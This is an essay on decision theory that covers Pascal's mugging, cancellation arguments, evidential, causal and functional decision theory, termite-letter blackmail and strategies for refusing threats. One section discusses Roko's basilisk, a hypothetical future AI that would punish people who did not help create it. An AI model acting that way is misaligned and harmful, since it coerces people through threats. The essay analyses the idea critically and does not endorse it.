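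Evidence that the stranger has no powers also does little to separate the two kinds of wizard. It counts against both, because a reverser needs the powers as much as an enforcer does. Suppose the two were equally likely before the demand, and enforcers would make it twice as often as reversers. The stranger is then twice as likely to be an enforcer as a reverser, however improbable both are.

By conservation of expected evidence, if asking for five dollars makes a stranger less likely to be a wizard, then not asking makes a stranger slightly more likely to be one. People who walk past you silently are therefore more likely to be wizards than the mugger is. That still gives you no reason to refuse him, because you can't tell from their silence what they would want you to do with the money.

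The problem could arise even without a mugger. A commenter in *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* observes that the existence of monotheistic religion is weak evidence for a god who tortures people forever if they steal from the cookie jar. A powerful AI probably shouldn't destroy all cookie jars in response, because there is no reason to expect that hypothesis to outweigh all the others, but some hypothesis would outweigh the rest.

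*mhampton's shortform*, on LessWrong, describes a version in which the stranger asks for no money. He tells Pascal that he has claimed an apple tree in the park, and that he will create and kill 3^^^3 people if Pascal takes an apple. The apples are worth five dollars to Pascal. Leaving the apples alone seems more reasonable to mhampton than paying the mugger, although both would cost the same, and he wonders whether this is only a prejudice in favor of doing nothing. One reply is that the mugger has an obvious motive to lie and the man with the apple tree doesn't, so there is one less reason to doubt the man's threat. But he has also been following Pascal's daily walks to warn him about the apples, and that behavior is itself a reason to doubt him.

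### Can a threat be too big to believe?

A comment on *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (2025), a LessWrong post that compares ways of deciding which long shots to ignore, considers increasingly large offers of money for a ride to San Francisco. An offer of twenty dollars is credible. If someone offers a billion dollars, they are probably lying, or you misheard them. Nobody could pay 3^^^3 dollars. Larger offers are more likely to be lies, mistakes or misunderstandings, and the same is surely true of threats.

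A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* said he would worry if someone demanded $5,000 and threatened to kill one person. He would worry very slightly less if the threat was to kill ten people, about a tenth as much if it was to kill a thousand, and not at all if it was to kill a million. He concluded that, beyond some point, a threat's credibility falls faster than its size grows. Yudkowsky replied that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and couldn't assume that it was improbable just because it would kill everyone. That is a good argument about bombs, but it is weaker for threats because a mugger can choose how many deaths to threaten.

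A more ambitious argument starts from that choice. If bigger numbers work better, a mugger will name the biggest one he can think of. So the larger the number, the surer you can be that he picked it for effect, regardless of what he can actually do. According to this argument, once the number is large enough, his making the threat is evidence against it, and at some still larger number, paying him is more likely to bring about the deaths than refusing is.

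The standard objection is that belief doesn't fall fast enough. Someone who threatens 3^^^3 people is much less likely to be telling the truth than someone who threatens one, but not 3^^^3 times less likely. Bayes' rule even sets a floor:

P(wizard | threat) = P(wizard and threat) / P(threat) ≥ P(wizard and threat)

The inequality holds because P(threat) can't be more than 1. However many liars there are, the probability that the mugger is a wizard, given his threat, can't be lower than the probability you assigned, before he spoke, to a wizard turning up and making this threat. If that event takes a million bits to describe, the lower bound is about 1 in 10^301,030. The mugger can name a number larger than 10^301,030 with a tower of four threes, 3^(3^(3^3)).

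Even if the threat makes it less likely that he will punish refusal, it doesn't follow that paying is more dangerous. As with the silent strangers, nearly all of the lost probability goes to the possibility that he will do nothing. To conclude that paying is more dangerous, you need some reason to think that reversers would make enormous threats more often than enforcers would.

Suppose they would. The difference between p and q is then positive for small threats and negative for large ones. If it changes smoothly, it passes through zero at some size, and the two sides cancel only there. A machine that followed this reasoning would pay below that size and refuse to pay above it. A mugger who knew this could threaten to kill 3^^^^3 people unless the machine *kept* its five dollars, and the machine would hand over the money.

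### Many gods and many muggers

The best-known cancellation argument is the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager. One possible god might reward you for believing, but another might reward you for not believing. The "Professor God" in Yudkowsky's post, for example, admits only atheists to heaven. Yudkowsky thinks this reply easily defeats the original wager, because the rewards are all infinite and therefore the same size.

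Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the two sides give no answer rather than balancing. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* quotes an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek in which you resolve to wager for God only if your lottery ticket wins. One in a billion times infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same infinite expected value as wagering today, and so does almost any other plan. With finite stakes, halving the probability halves the expected value, so a mugger who is slightly more believable than his opposite outweighs him.

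Hiller and Hasan think a version of the reply works anyway, since somebody else might reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet. In their dialogue, several of the mugger's associates have joined him in the alley when a stranger appears and asks how anyone can be sure that they are on the mugger's side.

Their condition is that each outlandish outcome of handing over the wallet is matched by an outlandish outcome of keeping it, with the same probability and value. If so, Pascal can ignore them all. The stranger gives the example that the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if the mugger takes it home, but is just as likely to land in Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it. The mugger disputes that these are equally likely, on the grounds that Pascal's sink is probably bigger.

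The joke is also a good objection. A slightly bigger sink is a slightly better target, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, that slight difference would decide the matter.

Hiller and Hasan don't let Pascal ignore small probabilities in general. The mugger might knock him out at any of a vast number of instants, each with a minute probability. Backing away lowers every one of those probabilities, and nothing offsets that benefit, so Pascal takes several quick steps back. He treats the slight harm from the exhaust of an unnecessary drive the same way. In their view, the mugger's offer is different because he has drawn attention to one remote possibility and left its counterparts unnoticed.

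That explains how the trick works on people, but not why the counterparts must match exactly. The stranger admits that Pascal should perhaps accept the offer if the totals on the two sides differ, and that some of the possibilities may be objectively likelier than others. He claims only that Pascal has no reason to favor either side. But having no reason to think two quantities differ doesn't give you a reason to think they are equal. For example, you may have no idea whether Leeds or Bristol has more pigeons, but that doesn't make it likely that they have exactly the same number.

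Sanjay's post makes the same move with an "anti-mugger" whom Pascal can't see, and who will reward him handsomely for refusing. One of the replies shows how little it takes to upset the balance. Some philosophers hold that testimony is a basic source of evidence, so that a person's saying something is always at least a tiny reason to believe it. The mugger has testified and the anti-mugger hasn't. You may be nearly certain that these philosophers are wrong, but you can't be completely certain. Say there is one chance in a million that they are right, and that if they are, the mugger is 1% more believable than the anti-mugger. If the two are otherwise equal, that gives the mugger an overall edge of one part in 100 million, which is far more than he needs. (Hiller and Hasan could answer that this mugger's testimony counts against him. That would replace one imbalance with another.)

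Sanjay applies the same test to research on AI safety. He asks whether research done now might do as much harm as good if human-level AI is extremely unlikely for the next 200 years. A commenter replies that people who work toward a goal are generally more likely to advance it than to set it back. That presumption seems fair, and it resembles the presumption that people who make threats mean what they say. Either presumption could be weak, but a cancellation argument works only if the presumption carries no weight at all.

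If you let outlandish possibilities offset a mugger's threat, they may also be hard to keep out of ordinary decisions. In a footnote, *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* describes a lottery ticket, given as a birthday present, with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning $50 million, which makes it worth $5 on average. But perhaps we live in a simulation, and the beings who run it dislike gambling and will punish you horribly for taking part. The ticket is worth having only if you are sure enough that this is false. You could reply that they might reward gamblers instead, but then your decision about the present depends on comparing two wild guesses about beings you know nothing about.

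The post's more modest conclusion from the same considerations is that either choice may be permissible if you can't tell whether paying or refusing has the higher expected value. You could then pay or keep your five dollars without claiming that the two options have equal expected value.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to create it. The idea is called "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills people who look at it, because the AI would punish only people who had heard of the idea. A common reply is the many-gods argument with AIs in place of gods. For every AI that would punish you for not helping, you can imagine another that would punish you for helping.

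Cancellation is more likely to work here than with the mugger, because nobody has actually made a threat. You have imagined one AI and can imagine its opposite just as easily, and no testimony favors either. But the two AIs are not equally plausible, because it's easy to see why an AI that wanted to exist would want helpers, and harder to see why one would punish the people who had helped to create it.

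The reply also fails if the other AIs are merely rivals. Suppose three AIs are equally likely, exactly one of them will exist, and each would punish everyone who hadn't helped it in particular. Helping the first gives you a two in three chance of punishment, while helping none makes punishment certain, so you still have a reason to help one of them even though their demands conflict. The reasons cancel only if some of the AIs are reversers, which punish people for helping at all, or if the AIs punish people who helped a rival more harshly than people who did nothing. In this example, the options tie if the punishment for helping a rival is one and a half times as severe as the punishment for doing nothing.

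The higher the stakes, the more exact the tie has to be. If the punishment is an unpleasant year for one person, a rough balance will do, and the small chance that any of this happens may be reason enough to ignore it. If the AI would torture 3^^^^3 copies of you, the tie has to be as impossibly precise for the basilisk as for the mugger.

### Answers that don't need a balance

If cancellation can't be exact, there are other ways to keep the five dollars. One is to refuse threats as a matter of policy. Another is to deny that harm can grow without limit. If your utility function, which measures how good or bad outcomes are for you, is bounded, then 3^^^^3 deaths may be hardly worse than some much smaller catastrophe. Suppose nothing could be worse to you than losing $10^20. At a probability of 1 in 10^301,030, the expected loss is far less than a cent, and you no longer have to worry about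 anti-muggers. But the bound might be very high, and *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* reports that critics have found contradictions in both bounded and unbounded utility functions.

Or you might start with a much lower prior. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested penalizing hypotheses on which you hold the fate of a vast number of people. If 3^^^^3 people exist, at most a handful can be in that position, so your chance of being one of them is roughly 1 in 3^^^^3. The prior probability then shrinks as fast as the stakes grow. But then nothing could ever change your mind, which is the problem that gives *Pascal's Muggle* its title. Yudkowsky estimates that overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) would take roughly 10^100 bits of evidence. No human brain could take in that much, so you would remain unpersuaded even if a real wizard worked miracles in front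 of you.

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal also tries assigning lower probabilities to larger promised rewards. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that for any offer of x days of bliss, 2^x others like him are silently making the same promise. Pascal can still refuse if he makes the probability fall faster, but he has to admit that he chose the faster rate only to avoid paying.

There may be no total to calculate in any case. *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* refers to a proof by Peter de Blanc that, with a prior like Solomonoff's and most sensible unbounded utility functions, expected utility doesn't converge. The running total never settles as you include more remote possibilities. There could always be another mugger around the corner who will offer 4^^^4 lives for your last five dollars, and someone further on who will offer more. The net effect of complying is then undefined,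 not zero. Even if every possible disaster from refusing were matched by an equal one from paying, they would sum to zero only if you added them in pairs.

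## When your own answer to a threat is treated as evidence

In the cases so far, the evidence came from other people, who made threats or kept quiet. Your own reply can also be evidence. If people who give in to demands differ from people who don't, then finding yourself about to give in is evidence about facts that were settled before you replied. Choosing a reply because it would be better news about those facts is a tempting mistake. It differs from the mistake in the five-step argument, but conservation of expected evidence helps to expose both.

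### Good news and good effects

According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace the difference to how the theories treat facts that your act can't influence. To evaluate an act, an evidentialist uses P(K | act), the probability of such a fact K given that you perform the act, while a causal decision theorist uses plain P(K).

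The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. Before you choose, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in the closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects you to take both. An evidentialist takes only the closed box, because people who do so can expect $990,000 and people who take both can expect $11,000. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the million is already there or not, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed one.

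### A letter about termites

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case called evidential blackmail, which looks much worse for evidentialists than Newcomb's problem, where reasonable people disagree. An AI agent that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A famously honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The message explains all this without revealing which of the two is true. An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying is a sign that it will lose only $100 million, while refusing is a sign that it will lose $150 million.

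Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a later version, called XOR blackmail after the programmer's term for "exactly one of these two". You have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts what you would do if you got a certain letter. In the letter, she explains that she has sent it only because exactly one of these is true:

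- the rumor is false, and you are going to pay her $1,000 when you get the letter
- the rumor is true, and you are not going to pay

Assume for now that she never makes a mistake. There are four cases.

| | You are someone who pays | You are someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter, and you lose $1,000,000 | Letter, and you lose $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter, and you lose $1,000 | No letter, and you lose nothing |

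The letter arrives, and an evidentialist reasons as follows.

1. The predictor is honest, so exactly one of her two statements is true.
2. If I pay, the second statement is false, so the first is true and I have no termites. I lose $1,000.
3. If I refuse, the first statement is false, so the second is true and I have termites. I lose $1,000,000.
4. Paying is better news by $999,000, so I pay.

Every probability in this reasoning is correct. But whether the house had termites was settled before the predictor wrote anything, and paying $1,000 doesn't change it. A homeowner who followed the same four steps would also pay $999,999.

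The evidentialist will pay even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and she is right 99% of the time. Given the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.01% if you pay and 50% if you refuse, so the evidentialist expects to lose about $1,100 by paying and $500,000 by refusing. With the same costs and the same 1% chance of termites, an evidentialist will pay any predictor who is right more than about 51.3% of the time.

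### Comparing two policies

An evidentialist holding the letter compares the two cells of the table that contain a letter, which lie on a diagonal. But you have to compare the two columns to find out what a policy of paying does for you.

Let p be the chance of termites before any letter arrives. The expected losses are

paying: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

refusing: p × $1,000,000

The probability of termites is p whether your policy is to pay or to refuse. Your policy affects only when you get the letter and whether you lose money to the predictor. A policy of paying has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the demand, which is $990 if p is 1% and the demand is $1,000. Out of 100 people who would pay, one has termites and gets no letter, and the other 99 each send the predictor $1,000 even though their houses are healthy. If all 100 would refuse instead, only the one with termites gets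 a letter.

If the stock-trading agent's policy is to refuse, it loses $0.6 million on average, from a 0.4% chance of a scandal that loses it $150 million. If its policy is to pay, it loses $100.2 million on average, because it still bears the loss from any scandal and also pays $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without one.

Conservation of expected evidence shows why the good news is worthless. For someone who pays, the balance is

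P(termites) = P(termites | letter) × P(letter) + P(termites | no letter) × P(no letter) = 0 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = p

and for someone who refuses, it is

P(termites) = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

To someone who pays, the letter is good news, because it lowers the chance of termites from 1% to zero. The absence of a letter must then be bad news, and it is terrible news, because it raises the chance from 1% to 100%. The evidentialist counts the first and forgets the second. (The five-step argument goes wrong in nearly the opposite way. It remembers the result that didn't happen, but applies it to the wrong person.)

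The theorem alone doesn't refute evidential decision theory. It guarantees that each line averages out to the probability you started with, but that probability is the same in both lines only because whether you have termites doesn't depend on your policy. An evidentialist can accept both lines and still pay, reasoning that the letter has come and the cases without a letter no longer matter. But they can't claim that being a person who pays makes termites any less likely.

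### How evidentialists reply

An older defense of evidential decision theory relies on self-knowledge. Suppose that smoking were harmless, but that a lesion caused both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking would then be evidence of the lesion, so an evidentialist would apparently have to give up a harmless pleasure. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that if you notice you are longing for a cigarette, you already have that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help in the termite case. The predictor's condition depends on what you do, not on your desires, so your act is still evidence even if you know your own mind perfectly.

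An evidentialist does better by deciding in advance. Before any letter arrives, they can compare the two columns like anyone else, and with p at 1% they would pay up to $990 to be bound to refuse. But they have to think of the problem in time. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers agents who stick to the plan that was best at the outset, and notes that they don't need a separate commitment step. This solves the problem, but such agents no longer choose each act by how good the news of it would be. Other evidentialists don't think they need a solution. In a related debate, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that a sure loss visible from some earlier standpoint is irrelevant if you never occupied that standpoint.

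Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests another solution. If the blackmailer predicts you by simulating you, you can't know whether you are the real person or the simulation, because a simulation that could tell the difference would be useless for predicting you. You should therefore reason more impartially, as if you didn't yet know your own situation.

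Whether this stops the evidentialist from paying depends on what you infer from reading the letter. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation of you reading the letter, and you care about the real house even if you are the simulated reader. Someone in your position then reads a letter whether or not there are termites. If you conclude that reading it is no evidence about termites, the chance of termites stays at 1% whether or not you pay, so paying wastes money.

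But some philosophers think that you are more likely to be in a world with more copies of you in it. On this view, if you are someone who pays, the chance of termites is about 0.5%, because there are two readers (the simulated one and the real one) when the house is healthy and only one when it has termites. If you are someone who refuses, there are two readers when the house has termites and one when it is healthy, so the chance is about 2%. An evidentialist values that difference at nearly $15,000, and so still pays. The reply also fails if the predictor doesn't simulate you but uses some other method, such as asking your sister.

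The termite letter seems fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. They call a problem fair if your beliefs about it are accurate and the outcome depends only on how you behave in it. Some people defend evidentialists by calling the case unfair, because blackmail is an attack and somebody could design an attack on the followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a mind reader who punished people for holding a particular theory would prove nothing about the theory. But the predictor in the termite case doesn't care why you would pay, and she would write just as readily to a causal decision theorist who paid out of superstition.

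The termite case isn't really blackmail either, as Yudkowsky remarks in *Termite dilemma*, a wiki entry on it. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't offer to remove them. In the terms of the earlier examples, she is neutral, and complying has no net effect.

For readers who find the case unfair because of the predictor, Isaacs and Levinstein offer one without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. He then goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes either red or green. It is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will also be red. His captors erase his memory between rounds. John is certain that he always makes the same choice, and he now sees a red light.

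If John is someone who refuses, the chance of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, some of the red lights he sees are rigged, so a red light is weaker evidence and the chance is between 50% and 90%. An evidentialist therefore pays the dollar, even though the coin landed long ago and paying only makes the evidence less reliable. Isaacs and Levinstein think this case gives stronger support than XOR blackmail does to the philosopher David Lewis's old charge that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". They admit that the calculation depends on a disputed view about evidence and memory loss. On a rival view, paying doesn't lower John's estimate.

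### What your answer tells you about other people

Your reply can be good evidence about people who reason as you do. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) builds an argument on this. It changes Newcomb's problem so that the clear box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the closed box holds ten doses or none. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many people like you who face similar choices. Your taking only the closed box is then evidence that they will do the same and save more lives. This raises the stakes for an evidentialist but not for a causal decision theorist, since your choice has no effect on those people.

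If the predictor is perfect, taking one box is better by nine lives according to evidential decision theory and worse by one life according to causal decision theory, counting only one person's choice. For someone who gives the evidential theory a 10% chance of being right and weights the stakes accordingly, the expected gain and expected loss from taking one box are both 0.9 lives. If one other person's choice is perfectly correlated with theirs, the expected gain doubles and taking one box becomes the better option. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that altruistic people who are unsure which theory is correct should usually act as evidentialists, even if they think the causal theory is considerably more likely. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether people should hedge between decision theories like this at all.

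A similar correlation can matter when you receive a threat. Suppose a gang demands $100 each from you and 99 other shopkeepers. It does $1,000 of damage to any shop that refuses, but it can attack only five shops. You are sure the other shopkeepers think exactly as you do. If you are an evidentialist, you expect to lose $100 if you all pay and $50 on average if you all refuse, so you refuse. A causal decision theorist who expects the other 99 to pay chooses between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and so pays.

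The gang is just as dangerous in both calculations. Your refusal was evidence about the other shopkeepers, whose problem is the same as yours. The gang's problem is whom to rob, and however alike the victims are, it doesn't follow that the gang reasons the same way. For your reply to be evidence about some agent B, this has to hold:

P(B is an enforcer | you refuse) ≠ P(B is an enforcer | you comply)

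Your answer to a threat might be evidence about how B will act if B is your brother or has studied you closely. It isn't evidence just because B makes threats, or stayed silent while someone else made one. Step 4 of the five-step argument requires your complying to be evidence that silent people are reversers, and it is hard to see why your decision to comply should raise the probability that a retired teacher in Lisbon would punish you for complying.

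Agents who reason alike can also have different aims. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin whose decisions always match yours, but who plays for half as much money and gives his winnings to an "anti-charity" that undoes the work of your charity. For an evidentialist, his existence cuts the advantage of taking one box from $9,600 to $4,800, because he takes one box whenever you do, and his expected gain offsets half of yours.

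### Refusing so that nobody asks

A better reason to refuse threats is that some people won't bother to threaten you if they know you don't give in. This reason doesn't involve treating your reply as evidence about facts that are already settled.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer knows a secret that would cost both of you $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless you send her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She is a perfect predictor and runs the program only if she foresees that you will pay. Once it is running, evidentialists and causal decision theorists both pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She foresees this, so she runs it. Someone she expected to refuse would have lost nothing.

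The termite letter and the program look alike, but a policy of refusing affects only which letters you receive in the termite case, while with the program it prevents the harm, because the blackmailer's decision depends on what she expects of you. She is also certainly an enforcer. So you can accept that a threat is strong evidence of danger and still have a reason to be someone who refuses, even if nobody else would punish you for complying.

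Causal decision theorists can accept much of this too. They will bind themselves in advance, or refuse one blackmailer to deter later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares go further with functional decision theory, in which you ask which output of your decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The procedure is a mathematical function that other people may also be computing or predicting. They compare this to two calculators that don't affect each other. If both work properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too. Similarly, if your procedure's output were "refuse", an accurate blackmailer would have predicted it and left you alone. So you should refuse even if you never committed yourself and the program is already running. In the termite case, functional decision theorists refuse because changing the output changes whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

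The case for refusing depends heavily on how accurate the prediction is. If the blackmailer is wrong 1% of the time in each direction, people who refuse lose $10,000 on average, because one in a hundred of them gets blackmailed anyway, while people who pay lose $990. With these stakes, refusing is the better policy only if she is wrong less than about once in a thousand cases. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that nobody has a general method for working out what depends on a function's output, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

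In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls the advice to refuse "insane". Suppose a secret would ruin you if it got out, the blackmailer wants one dollar, and you are certain never to face anything like this again. Schwarz writes that of course you should pay. He accepts that people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

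He also questions the claim that functional decision theorists do better. If you compare people who have already received the threat, those who pay come out ahead. If you compare whole lives, those who refuse may come out ahead because they receive fewer threats, though that depends on who else is around. And there is another way to get the same protection, which is to care about different things. A proud person who would rather go down with a blackmailer than submit to her will refuse on ordinary causal grounds, and blackmailers who know this will stay away. (In the mechanical case, it would take a lot of pride, worth more than $999,000.)

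I think Schwarz's distinction between the two comparisons is the right place to locate the disagreement, but it leaves an ordinary question about numbers.

Suppose shopkeepers who are known to pay have a 20% chance each month of receiving a demand for $100. Half of the people who make these demands are bluffing, and the other half do $1,000 of damage if the shopkeeper refuses. Paying then costs an average of $20 a month, and refusing costs an average of $500 per threat. A shopkeeper known to refuse loses less than one known to pay only if threats arrive in fewer than 4% of months, so the reputation for refusing has to deter more than four-fifths of threats.

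One compromise discussed online is to give in only some of the time, just rarely enough that no one gains by threatening you. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. A fair arrangement would be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average.

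Now suppose the other driver commits to going straight. If you swerve with probability *q*, the other driver's average payoff is

5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 105*q* − 100

This is less than 2 as long as *q* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%, so you swerve 97% of the time. The other driver gets 1.85 on average and would have done better to accept the coin toss. You get −3.97 on average, which is worse than the −1 you would get by always swerving, but far better than the −100 you would get by never giving in to a driver who really has committed.

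To calculate *q*, you need to know what the other side stands to gain and lose. Suppose a man demands $100 from you, and breaking your windows if you refuse would take $25 worth of effort and risk. He breaks even on average if you pay 20% of the time, so you should pay slightly less often than that. If breaking windows takes no effort or risk, any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile, and only never paying removes his incentive. If he enjoys breaking windows, no policy removes it. Defenders of this approach recommend refusing outright when you know nothing about the other side's payoffs.

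Schwarz's objection also applies to the remaining 3%. If the other car is coming and its driver can't turn, you lose 1 by swerving and 100 by going straight, whatever policy you wish the driver had expected from you.
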